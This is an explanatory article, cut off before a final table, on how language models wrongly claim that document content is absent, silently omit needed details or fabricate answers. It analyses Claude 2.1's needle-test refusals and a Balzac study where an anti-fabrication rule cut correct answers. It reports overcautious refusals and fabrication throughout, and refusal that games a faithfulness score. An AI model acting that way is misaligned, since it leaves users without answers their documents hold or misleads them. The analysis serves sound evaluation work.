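# False "not found" answers and silent omissions when language models answer questions about documents

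## What counts as a false "not found" answer

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can answer questions about a document the user supplies, such as a contract, a research paper or a patient's notes. Their errors include both false statements about the document and gaps. A model may reply that the document has no answer when it has one, or it may give an answer that leaves out something the reader needed.

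Take an invented case. A tenant has an 80-page lease, and a clause on page 61 lets the tenant end it by giving ninety days' written notice by registered post. The tenant uploads the lease and asks how to end it. The model might give any of these replies:

- "Give ninety days' written notice by registered post."
- "Give thirty days' written notice by registered post."
- "The lease does not say."
- "I did not find it in the pages I was given."
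- "Give ninety days' written notice."

The tenant has asked an *answerable question*, meaning one whose answer is in the documents the system is supposed to cover. The first reply in the list answers it in full. "Thirty days" is a *wrong answer*, specific and incorrect. "The lease does not say" is a *false absence claim*, because it says the lease lacks the answer, which is on page 61. "I did not find it in the pages I was given" is an *abstention*. It openly declines to answer and makes no claim about the rest of the lease. "Ninety days", with no mention of registered post, is a *silent omission*, because it leaves out required content without any sign that something is missing.

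The abstention leaves the tenant knowing to check the lease, whereas the false absence claim may well stop the tenant from looking. The silent omission is perhaps the hardest to catch, because every word of it is true. A tenant who relies on it may send an email ninety days ahead and fail to meet the clause, which requires registered post. Whether the answer has to mention registered post depends on the question. If the tenant had asked only how long the notice period is, "ninety days" would be a complete answer.

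In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) collected real cases by having scientists question a system about their own papers. One question was how a team had characterized its microphones before deployment. The system correctly listed four kinds of measurement but left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test conditions. The experts said the description would mislead without these details. One of the scientists worried that a user who had not read the paper closely would never learn that the system had skipped an important section.

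Suppose the tenant also asks whether the lease allows a dog, and nothing in the 80 pages deals with animals. If the model replies "Yes, with the landlord's written consent", that is a *fabricated answer*, a specific answer to a question that the document does not answer. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) gives another example. A model was asked which YouTube video a slide deck used to illustrate weak data leadership. The deck mentions no video, but one slide shows a man holding stacks of money, and the model replied that the slides used a clip from *Breaking Bad*.

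"The lease does not say" is the right answer to the question about the dog but a false answer to the other question. A reader can't tell from the wording whether it is true.

### The scope of an absence claim

"The lease does not say" is a factual claim about all 80 pages, although it can sound like a polite way of declining to answer. A single clause that gives the answer makes it false. It is also harder to check than a positive answer, because a reader can check "ninety days" by opening page 61 but has to go through the whole lease to confirm that something is absent.

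Whether a "not found" answer is true depends on how much of the document it covers. Many systems give the model only a few passages from a long document. Suppose the tenant's system supplies six passages, none of them from page 61. The answer "these passages do not say" would be true, but "the lease does not say" would be false. The six passages give the model no grounds for the broader statement.

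Martin-Boyle and colleagues report cases of both wordings. Asked about the microphone architecture in one paper, the system replied that the type was "not explicitly stated in the provided context", although the paper's entire purpose was to explain that architecture. Asked about another paper's results, it replied that the numbers "are not provided in the paper", although they were in a table on page 8. The second reply is false whatever text the model had received. The first could be literally true if the search step had failed to supply the relevant sentences, and a reader who sees only the reply cannot tell whether it is true.

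In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) state exactly when a "no" is justified. S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence. When nothing in the evidence supports a "yes", the answer "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that the evidence fully covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". Their example is a question about whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain phrase in its title. A full index of the conference's titles justifies a "no", but the top twenty results of a keyword search or a full index of the main track alone do not, even when all three show the same titles. In the lease case, six retrieved passages are like the keyword search results, and a complete copy of the chapter on rent is like the main-track index.

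One study tested whether models consider how much the evidence covers before answering "no". It used 2,500 pairs of test items in which the question and the visible facts stayed the same and only the coverage of the evidence changed. With no special instructions, the models answered "no" in 37.2% (Qwen3.5-9B), 40.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76.0% (Gemma-4-12B) of the cases where the evidence did not justify it. The opposite error, answering "unknown" when the evidence justified a "no", was rarer (21.6%, 11.8% and 0.9%). The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial, correctly answering "unknown" at most 27.9% of the time under any of the four main prompts. Retrieved passages often reach a model in a similar form, with no label to show how much of the document they represent. Prompting helped, but reducing one error could increase the other. Telling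 Qwen to default to "unknown" when in doubt cut its unjustified "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised the opposite error from 13.2% to 30.6%. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better. The test also leaves out questions whose answer is in the evidence, so it does not measure how often models overlook an answer that is there.

A "not found" answer can be true without being justified. If a model sees only six passages from a lease and correctly answers that the lease does not say whether the tenant may keep a dog, it is right by luck, and a scorer who checks only whether the answer is true will give it full credit.

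Some replies don't specify how much of the document they cover. The sample instructions in OpenAI's help page *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* tell the model to reply "No information found" when it cannot find the answer in the document. A tenant asking about a lease would probably take that reply to mean that the answer isn't anywhere in the lease, even if the model had received only part of it.

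### How the text reaches the model

A model answers from its *context*, the text it is given, which includes the user's question, any instructions and some or all of the document. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest approach is to put the whole document in the context. For a PDF, the context includes both the extracted text and an image of each page, according to OpenAI's developer guide.

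The alternative is *retrieval*, a search step that picks passages from a larger collection and puts only those in the context. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as finding documents that match a query in meaning and passing them to a language model, which extracts the answer. In a common version, software cuts the text into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. It converts the question in the same way and takes the passages with the nearest vectors. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) expresses the probability of an answer y as P(y | x, R), where x is the question and R is the set of retrieved passages, five in the paper's experiments.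 The expression includes nothing else from the document, so page 61 has no influence on the reply if it is not in R.

Search by meaning can miss a relevant passage when the user and the document use different words. The tenant may ask how to "end" the lease when the clause uses the phrase "determination of the term". Martin-Boyle and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks about "noise" when the paper discusses "acoustic emissions". To reduce such misses, their system took the twelve sentences nearest to the question, added key phrases from them to the query, and searched again until it had sixty sentences.

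Commercial products often combine the two arrangements. OpenAI describes a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text in the context and all of the text in a search index, and warns that the details may change. It equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages, or 640 tokens a page, so the 80-page lease fits in the context at about 51,000 tokens, but five such leases, at about 256,000, are too long. The system divides half of the 110,000 tokens evenly among the files and the other half in proportion to what remains of each, so every lease gets 22,000 tokens, or about 34 pages. If those are the opening pages, as they are when a single file is too long, then page 61 is only in the search index, and a tenant who got the right answer from one lease could get "no information found" after uploading four more.

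### Where an answer drops out

A model can fail to give an answer that is in the lease for three reasons. The relevant text may never reach the model, the model may receive the text but not use it, or the model may identify the text but treat it as too weak to rely on.

Text can fail to reach the model because of bad parsing (converting the file into text), truncation or failed retrieval. In one case from *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, the answer was in a chart, which the parser replaced with an image placeholder. Given only the text, the model replied that the document "does not provide any evidence or chart on page 14". Given the page image, the same model read the correct figure, 21%. Across answerable questions about charts, it declined to answer 28.1% of the time with parsed text alone and 7.3% of the time with page images added. A scanned lease is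 a more extreme case, since a scan may have no usable text layer. On scanned documents, the model was 4.0% accurate when it worked from the text stored in the file.

Truncation means cutting a text off at a limit. *Upload as Text*, from the open-source chat program LibreChat, warns that anything past the limit is "dropped without warning". Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses* says that for some tasks Copilot reads only the beginning of a document and ignores the rest. It adds that length typically does not stop Copilot from answering a question about one specific topic, and that summaries suffer more.

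Retrieval fails when the search ranks the needed page too low. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* compared six search methods on documents that averaged 48 pages. The best method ranked 81.0% of the needed pages in its top five results, while BM25, a standard keyword method, ranked 58.1% there. On questions that needed several pages, accuracy fell from 39.2% to between 15.9% and 18.5% when one of those pages was removed.

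Text can also be in the context and have no effect on the answer. In one experiment, researchers gave the model every page it needed, then added up to 18 related pages it did not need, and accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.2%. One question asked for the full title of the paper that had proposed a certain method. The model answered correctly until the extra pages included the title page of the survey it was reading, and then it gave the survey's title instead. *A-RAG* (2026) studies a system in which the model runs its own searches, and it counts cases where the model read a passage containing the answer but other information distracted it. These cases made up 40% and 71% of the errors in the model's chains of reasoning on two test sets.

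The remaining possibility is that the model can read the answer but still doesn't give it. A question in the document study asked how many people in India used a debit card in the year e-commerce sales reached 11 billion dollars. Answering it required two charts, one for the year and one for the count. With no special instruction, the model correctly answered 399 million. Given the same two pages and an instruction to reply "Not answerable" if the evidence lacked the answer, it replied "Not answerable". Across all answerable questions, that instruction raised refusals from 6.2% to 27.7%, while correct refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 45.5% to 74.6%. Asking the model to reason step by step first reduced the false refusals to 19.9%. We can only infer that the model had picked out the figures before it declined, since its two-word reply doesn't show any earlier steps. The comparison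 does show that the model could read the charts and that the instruction changed its answer.

The kind of reply does not show where the answer was lost. In one case, researchers removed one of the two pages that a sentence was split across, and the model gave a nearby section heading as the answer instead of declining to answer. To find where the answer was lost, someone has to check the context. The diagnostic procedure in *RAGExplorer* (2026) first checks whether the context contained the needed evidence, and classes an error as "not extracted" only if all of that evidence was there.

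### The grid, and the names for its cells

Two facts place any reply: whether the documents answer the question, and whether the reply gives an answer.

| | Gives an answer | Gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable** (how to end the lease) | Correct answer, wrong answer, or an answer with a silent omission | False absence claim or abstention |
| **Unanswerable** (whether a dog is allowed) | Fabricated answer | True absence claim or abstention |

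Error rates are calculated within each row of the grid, so that a system's correct refusals don't mask its false absence claims. The grid alone doesn't distinguish silent omissions from correct answers, because both fall in the same cell. To tell them apart, a grader has to know what a full answer contains.

Researchers have no shared terms for these cells. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query". The definition covers refusals of harmful requests, expressions of uncertainty and replies that offer conflicting conclusions. The survey also recognizes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then guesses. Its grid sorts replies to questions that deserve an answer into correct, incorrect and abstained. If the lease does answer the question, "The lease does not say" and "I did not find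 it in the pages I was given" would both count as abstained, though only the first is false. The survey lists "abstained responses on safe prompts" as one name for the rate of such replies, but that phrase comes from research on harmful requests and is a poor fit for questions about a lease.

Researchers give similarly broad instructions to a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), the judge counts "I don't know", other signs of high uncertainty and objections to the question as abstentions. The judge in the document study must mark "the document does not provide this" as an abstention, so the study's "false refusals" include false absence claims. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses "refusal" for declining to answer when the context is flawed, which is usually the right thing to do. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness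 Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), a paper on extracting data from company reports, instead uses *refusal* for a category of failure that includes "I cannot find". Its completeness score gives full marks to a confident wrong answer, so "thirty days" would count as complete.

*A-RAG* uses a narrower label, "Model Gave Up", for cases where the model used up its searches and claimed "information not found". These made up 3% of the failures on one test set and 33% on the other. The paper has a separate count for cases where the collection really lacked the answer. "Missing" is the easiest of the terms to misread. In *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval systems, a missing answer is a reply such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry I can't find", an empty reply, or a request to clarify the question. In *RAGExplorer*, "missing content" means that the documents lacked the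 answer and the system gave one anyway, which is the opposite error from a false "not found" answer.

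## Claude 2.1 and the planted sentence it would not use

On 21 November 2023 Anthropic released Claude 2.1, which could take in 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, twice as much as the previous version. Greg Kamradt tested it the same day with a method he had tried on OpenAI's GPT-4 two weeks earlier. As *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) describes, the tester plants a fact (the "needle") in a long stretch of other text (the "haystack") and asks the model for it, then repeats this with the needle at different depths and the haystack at different lengths.

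Kamradt planted a sentence, the needle, in a haystack of essays by the investor Paul Graham, many of them about startups. The sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as "the best thing to do in San Francisco". The question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show 35 needle depths and 35 context lengths, from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, for a total of 1,225 combinations. GPT-4 graded the replies.

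Claude 2.1 scored 27%, and its accuracy fell as the text grew longer. GPT-4, tested up to 128,000 tokens, had lost accuracy only in long texts, mostly when the planted sentence was between 10% and 50% of the way through. According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, Claude often replied with some version of "the essay does not provide a definitive answer".

That reply is a claim about the essays, so it counts as a false absence claim if the planted sentence answers the question. This is debatable because of the word "definitive" and the difference between "best" and "most fun". Even so, a user who wanted to know what the essays contained on the subject would have missed the one relevant sentence. The 27% does not measure how often such replies occur, because the score does not separate missing answers from wrong ones.

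### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic trained Claude 2.1 on feedback about long-document tasks, partly to stop it from making claims that a document does not support. *Introducing Claude 2.1* (Anthropic, 2023) reported 30% fewer incorrect answers than the previous version gave, and a three to four times lower rate of wrongly concluding that a document supports a claim. Anthropic believed that this kind of training had also made the model less likely to answer from a sentence that did not fit the text around it.

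In effect, the training would have made the model require more support before it answers. Requiring more support blocks unsupported claims, but also true answers that rest on one odd sentence.

The two published improvements can't show whether this happened. Both concern false statements, and a model that declines more often will make fewer of them even if it reads no better. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from March 2024, describes this trade-off for general-knowledge questions, where models that often say they don't know make fewer mistakes but also decline some questions they would have got right. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* adds that the document evaluations were "still in early stages of development". The direct test would compare models trained with and without the data in question, but Anthropic reported no such comparison.

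It did report two smaller experiments. In one, its staff inserted a line declaring May 23rd "National Needle Hunting Day" into a US government spending bill. Claude 2.1 noticed the line but was reluctant to claim that the holiday was real. This is the best evidence that the model could find a planted sentence and still hesitate to rely on it, but it is only one example, and the doubt was sensible.

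The other experiment used a sentence that Graham wrote himself. In an essay about Viaweb, his startup, he mentions taking a snapshot of its website a few hours before the announcement of its sale to Yahoo. Anthropic shuffled the essays so that this sentence appeared at different depths, and asked Claude 2.1 what the author did a few hours before the announcement. It answered correctly wherever the sentence was, with no change to the prompt.

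So the length of the text alone did not prevent the model from using a single sentence. But the two tests differ in more than whether the sentence fits the surrounding text. The Yahoo question repeats nine consecutive words of the line that answers it, while Kamradt's question uses "most fun" where the needle uses "best". The model may also have seen Graham's essays in training. A better control would be a newly written sentence about startups, with both questions equally close in wording to their answers.

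Anthropic's account also doesn't explain the effect of length. A tip about sandwiches is just as out of place in 10,000 tokens of startup essays as in 200,000, yet accuracy fell as the text got longer. Position also mattered. Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024) noted in *The Needle In a Haystack Test* that Claude always retrieved the needle when it was the first sentence. Perhaps a single sentence has less influence on the model's answer as the surrounding text grows. If so, reluctance and weak recall are hard to tell apart.

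### What a fixed opening changes

Anthropic then reran Kamradt's test with the sentence "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" added, and the score rose from 27% to 98%.

The sentence did not go into the user's question. As Willison (2023), in a note also titled *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, shows, it came after the marker that opens the model's turn, so that Claude had to continue from it as if it had written those words itself. This matters because a language model produces its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If x is the question, C the context and y the reply, the probability of the reply is

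P(y | x, C) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

With a fixed opening o, it becomes

P(y | x, C, o) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, C, o, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

"Unfortunately" is a much more plausible first word after a question than after a colon that introduces a quotation. With the opening in place, the model therefore copies out a sentence first, and the line about Dolores Park is already part of the text it is continuing when it answers. Without the opening, the model can write that the essays have no answer before it has produced any evidence either way.

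The 98% score shows that Claude 2.1 could retrieve the sentence at nearly every depth and length. In the failed trials, the model may have found the sentence and rejected it. The holiday example fits that explanation, and Anthropic later wrote that the opening "improves recall by reducing refusals". But the opening also changes the task, so the model may instead have missed the sentence in those trials. A model told to look for the most relevant sentence may find text that it would have missed while just answering the question.

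An earlier experiment suggests that quoting does help models find the relevant passage. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) tested Claude on multiple-choice questions about long documents stitched together from sections of a government publication. Each question had one right option and three wrong ones. Telling the model to copy out relevant quotes before choosing helped in every head-to-head comparison. None of the options was "not stated", so the model probably had little reluctance to overcome, and the gain must have come mostly from locating or using the right passage. Claude 2 improved from 93.9% to 96.1% with quotes and worked examples combined, so quoting accounts for an unknown part of that gain.

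Anthropic wrote that the new opening also improved performance on the Viaweb question, to 90–95%. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that Claude got this question right without the opening, wherever the line was, and Anthropic gave no baseline figure. If the opening did help with a sentence that belonged in the essays, it must do more than get Claude to use sentences that seem out of place.

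The remedy worked less well outside Anthropic. Dhinakaran and Jolley, of the company Arize, replaced the sandwich sentence with a random number that changed on every trial and used software to search each reply for it. With the new prompt, Claude 2.1's misses fell from 165 to 74, a cut of 55%, but they could not reproduce the 98%. Anthropic also ran a broader test, with 30 different needles and a second haystack of articles and professional documents. It reported that Claude 2.1 scored 94.5% with a nearly identical opening, but gave no score without the opening.

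In some of the original failures, the model probably found the sentence but rejected it, and in others it didn't find it. The published results don't give the proportions.

### The missing trial

All of these scores come from answerable questions. A system that always quoted the planted sentence and repeated it as fact would score 100%, whatever it did when a text had no answer.

Suppose the tenant's model must begin its reply about the dog with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Some sentence in the lease will always be the most relevant, even if it is only a clause about noise. The model might quote that clause and add that it doesn't settle the question, or it might infer from the clause that the lease forbids dogs, which would be a fabricated answer. Anthropic did not report testing this opening on questions whose answers were absent from the document, so its effect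 on the fabrication rate is unknown. Dhinakaran and Jolley mention a separate test of whether a system recognizes that it can't retrieve the data, but they give no result.

If the opening works by overriding the model's caution, it may also make the model fabricate answers it would otherwise have withheld. Conversely, *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* found that an instruction to reply "Not answerable" increased both correct and false refusals. A simple test would settle the matter for Claude 2.1. It would use the same essays without the needle and count how often the model still names something fun to do in San Francisco.

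Still, a model can quote a sentence without endorsing it. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 Opus, the planted sentence described figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the most delicious pizza topping combination, citing an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Opus quoted the sentence, then remarked that it seemed out of place among documents about programming and startups and that someone might have inserted it as a joke or a test. This response gives the reader both the sentence and a reason to doubt it, which is more useful than the answer alone or a claim that there is no answer. But Opus was a stronger model than Claude 2.1, and the documents did contain an answer, so the example is only mildly reassuring about questions the documents do not answer.

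### Whether planted sentences matter

A careful human reader might also distrust a sandwich tip in the middle of a startup essay, since people don't usually read such essays to find things to do in San Francisco. On this view, the model behaved sensibly in Kamradt's test. Anthropic acknowledged in the *Claude 3 Model Card* that the task's contrived nature could become a limitation as models improve.

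But real documents also contain isolated lines that decide a question. The clause that lets a tenant leave early may be in a schedule about parking, because someone added it late in the negotiations or copied it from another lease. A model that discounts a sentence because it is in an odd place will fail on such clauses. A test with planted sentences revealed this cause of reluctance, which Anthropic's evaluations of realistic tasks had not detected.

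The objection applies more strongly to the 27% score. A test using one strange sentence is a poor guide to how often Claude 2.1 failed on ordinary documents, and the Viaweb result suggests that the model did much better on those.

Later models do not seem to share the weakness that Anthropic described, a particular difficulty with using out-of-place sentences. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval company Chroma, tested 18 models with needles about writing and needles about information retrieval. In Graham's essays, the models did significantly better with the needles about retrieval, which were off topic. In a haystack of research papers, the choice of needle made little difference. The models also did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences, although a planted sentence ought to stand out more in orderly prose. Chroma cautions that two topics are too few to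 establish a rule.

### Recall over long contexts since 2023

Chroma found that all the models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Accuracy fell faster when the question and the needle had less similar wording, so the mismatch between "best" and "most fun" may have mattered. When the researchers added sentences that resembled the needle but did not answer the question, GPT models most often gave confident wrong answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer.

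The same behavior appeared with chat histories. Chroma tested models on full histories of about 113,000 tokens and on extracts of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. All the models did better on the extracts, and the gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because of what Chroma calls abstentions. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the dates "are not provided in the chat history", but they were, and the answer was six days. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores but did not close the gap.

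Quoting first also depends on accurate copying, which may be harder in some kinds of text. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on long stretches of code with a relevant snippet planted at the start, middle or end. The models scored well when they could pick the answer from a list, but had trouble reproducing the snippet word for word in an open reply.

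OpenAI's eight-needle test was a common measure of recall in 2026. The model has to reproduce the response to a particular one of several similar requests in a long conversation. Scores varied widely that spring. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% and Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5% with a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 at 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. At 256,000 tokens, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2%, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the drop to the older model's much larger allowance for reasoning.

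By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). On this test, at least, the best models have nearly solved the problem of finding a passage in a long text. But like Kamradt's test, it always asks for something that is in the conversation, so it doesn't measure the fabrication rate.

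## Instructions not to invent, tested on Balzac's novels

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested models on planted facts and on questions that the text does not answer. They ran every quiz twice, the second time with an added instruction not to make anything up. Developers often put such instructions in their prompts to prevent fabricated answers, but the experiment shows that they can also reduce the number of correct answers.

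The test used Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a cycle of loosely connected novels set in nineteenth-century France. The researchers summarized the first 38 novels, about two million tokens, section by section into texts of different lengths. They then inserted invented facts that fit the story. A model therefore had less reason to reject them as out of place than Claude 2.1 had with a sandwich tip inserted among startup essays. The longest text for each model filled its limit, which was 1,000,000 tokens for Gemini-2.5-flash, 272,000 for ChatGPT-5-mini, 175,000 for Claude-4.5-haiku and 128,000 for Deepseek-v3.2-chat.

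Each quiz had 30 questions, which the model answered in a single reply. Some tested "literal extraction", where the text states the answer word for word. Others tested "logical inference", where the answer follows from one or more stated facts. The rest had no answer in the text, and a model's "faithfulness" is the share of these for which it did not make up an answer. Judging by the scores, there were ten questions of each kind.

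In the main test, a single paragraph held all the planted facts. The researchers used ten text lengths, from 10% to 100% of the model's limit, and put the paragraph at ten depths in each, which makes 100 quizzes per prompt. In a second test, always at full length, they scattered ten fact sentences through the text in nine patterns:

- evenly (uniform)
- around the middle (normal, and the more sharply peaked Lorentzian)
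- toward the start or the end (exponential, Rayleigh, and the reverse of each)
- near both ends (arcsine)
- in two clumps (a bimodal mixture)

### The added rule

Both prompts instructed the model to give the most logical answer it could clearly infer from the text if the story did not state the information. The second prompt added one rule, which required the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied the information. The rule also prohibited assumptions and inferences beyond the text and ended with "Don't make it up."

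This rule both bans invention and supplies a sentence for declining to answer. The standard prompt has no such sentence, and its request for the most logical answer may encourage guessing. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of "Don't make it up".

The prescribed sentence is also a claim about the whole text, so a model that uses it when the text contains the fact is falsely claiming that the fact is absent, not abstaining.

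### Results for the four models

The table shows the percentage of questions each model handled correctly. The number before each slash is the average over all ten lengths, and the number after it is the score at full length.

| Model | Prompt | Literal extraction | Logical inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Standard | 98.4 / 99.0 | 98.5 / 98.0 | 86.5 / 86.0 |
| | With rule | 98.0 / 97.0 | 98.9 / 99.0 | 87.0 / 86.0 |
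| ChatGPT-5-mini | Standard | 96.4 / 89.0 | 95.8 / 88.0 | 74.1 / 73.0 |
| | With rule | 90.3 / 72.0 | 92.1 / 68.0 | 89.8 / 90.0 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | Standard | 78.7 / 68.0 | 58.5 / 48.0 | 83.2 / 78.0 |
| | With rule | 78.8 / 67.0 | 58.0 / 48.0 | 82.4 / 77.0 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | Standard | 99.4 / 99.0 | 93.6 / 92.0 | 86.7 / 84.0 |
| | With rule | 98.7 / 97.0 | 94.0 / 94.0 | 91.2 / 86.9 |

The rule had a large effect only on ChatGPT-5-mini. At full length, the model's extraction fell from 89% to 72% and its inference from 88% to 68%, while its faithfulness rose from 73% to 90%. That meant 17 fewer fabricated answers to 100 unanswerable questions, but also 37 fewer correct answers to 200 answerable ones. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this kind of loss a "Safety Tax" and, in the ICML 2026 abstract of *Not All Needles Are Found*, attribute it to "over-conservative refusal of present facts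 and evidence".

The rule lowered extraction and inference scores much less on shorter texts. The averages imply that, over the other nine lengths, it lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's extraction score by about 5 points and its inference score by about 2, and raised its faithfulness score by about 16. A developer who tried the rule only on shorter documents would see nearly all of the gain in faithfulness but little of the loss in extraction and inference.

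Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often people ask questions that the document doesn't answer. If u is the share of such questions, then at full length the rule prevents about 0.17u fabricated answers per question and loses about 0.185(1 − u) correct ones. If the two errors are equally harmful, the rule does more good than harm only when more than about 52% of questions are unanswerable. If a fabricated answer is ten times as harmful as a missing one, the threshold falls to about 10%.

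The rule changed very little for Gemini and Claude. At full length, Gemini still fabricated answers to 14% of the unanswerable questions and Claude to 23%. Deepseek's results were the most encouraging. Averaged over all lengths, its faithfulness rose by 4.5 points, while its extraction score fell by less than one point and its inference score did not fall, so a model can fabricate less without losing many correct answers.

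### A perfect score for refusing everything

A model that replied "Not mentioned in the text or story" to all 30 questions would score 100% on faithfulness and zero on everything else. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this problem "Faithfulness Masking". They found that ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness rose at the lengths and depths where its accuracy on answerable questions collapsed, and concluded that its high faithfulness scores there probably came from refusing to answer.

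The full-length results allow a rough check of how much of the improvement came from blanket refusal. Suppose the rule simply made the model refuse an extra share r of all questions, whether or not the text answered them. If its accuracy was a and its faithfulness f, they would become

a′ = a(1 − r) and f′ = f + (1 − f)r.

The fall in extraction from 89% to 72% implies a blanket refusal rate of r ≈ 0.19, and the fall in inference implies r ≈ 0.23. Refusals at that rate would have raised faithfulness from 73% to only about 79%, but it reached 90%. So blanket refusal explains perhaps a third of the gain. For the rest, the model must have distinguished, at least partly, between questions the text answered and questions it didn't, which the faithfulness score alone could not have shown.

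The same problem occurs in tests without documents. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest rate of invented answers among the questions it attempted in one test of factual knowledge, but it wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

One remedy is to test questions in pairs. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. Each pair contains a task the agent should do and a nearly identical one it should decline, and the agent scores only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 almost tied, at 59.5% and 59.4%, but Gemini was much better at doing the tasks it should do and Opus at declining the others. It is therefore still useful to report the two halves separately.

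### Did ChatGPT-5-mini refuse or guess wrong?

The judge in the Balzac experiment gave a zero to any wrong, partly correct or missing answer, so ChatGPT-5-mini's score of 72% doesn't show how many of the other 28 answers were refusals. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili infer refusal from the contrast between the two prompts.

The scattering test supports the inference that ChatGPT-5-mini replied "Not mentioned" to everything when given the rule. When the facts clustered around the middle in the normal pattern, the model scored 60% on extraction, 60% on inference and 80% on faithfulness with the standard prompt. With the rule, it scored 0%, 0% and 100%. The reversed Rayleigh pattern, which puts more of the facts toward the end, produced the same collapse. If the model had been guessing wrongly on all 20 answerable questions, it would probably have invented an answer to at least one of the other ten.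 Blank replies are also an unlikely explanation, because they should have failed on faithfulness too.

However, some scores also collapsed without the rule, apparently because the model refused the whole quiz. In the Lorentzian pattern, ChatGPT-5-mini scored 0%, 0% and 100% with both prompts. The paper lists this as a case where the rule drove scores to zero, but those scores were already zero without it. Claude-4.5-haiku had the same three scores with both prompts in the two-clump pattern.

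Scattering the facts by itself also lowered most models' scores. With the standard prompt at full length, Claude's extraction score was 68% when one paragraph held all the facts and averaged 34% across the nine scattered patterns. Gemini's fell from 99% to 81% and ChatGPT-5-mini's from 89% to 72%, while Deepseek's barely changed, at 98%. Adding the rule to the scattering test lowered Deepseek's average to 89%, a larger drop than in the main test.

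The results behind these averages are noisy, because the researchers ran each pattern only once per prompt, with one placement of ten facts. In the arcsine pattern, the rule lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's extraction score by 30 points and its inference score by 40 without improving its faithfulness. In the two-clump pattern, it lowered neither score and raised faithfulness by 20 points. A second random placement might well give different results.

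The main test has a similar weakness, because at full length the 100 answers of each kind came from only ten replies, one for each depth. Two more replies in which ChatGPT-5-mini refused everything would account for nearly all of the lost answers. The researchers' heatmaps fit this explanation. They show that, with the rule, inference accuracy fell to near zero when the paragraph was in the last quarter of the longest texts. A person who asks one question at a time might see a different refusal rate, since wrongly deciding that the facts are absent would then affect one answer instead of 20.

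ChatGPT-5-mini was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. A person who graded 60 answers without seeing its scores agreed with it on 59, which suggests the scores are reliable. But this check doesn't show how many of the zeros went to replies containing the exact sentence the rule prescribes. A text search could easily count those.

It is also unclear why the models differed so much. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that in some designs, a model's attention (the mechanism that weighs each part of the text) may spread too thinly over a long text, especially around the middle. They suggest that Deepseek might avoid this because it uses a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some parts of the network. They call this a hypothesis because the companies behind several of the models have not disclosed their designs. Text length could also explain the difference, since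 Deepseek's longest text was less than half as long as ChatGPT-5-mini's.

### Refusals near the context limit

Long texts can increase refusals even when the instructions stay the same. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote a program that generated an imaginary world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, and tested five models on texts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions were about facts in the text, and others were about facts it never gave. No model fabricated an answer in the 5,760 replies about absent facts.

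A third kind of question contained a false statement, such as "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?" The models seldom agreed with these statements, but they often declined to answer as the texts grew longer. This table shows the percentage of refusals:

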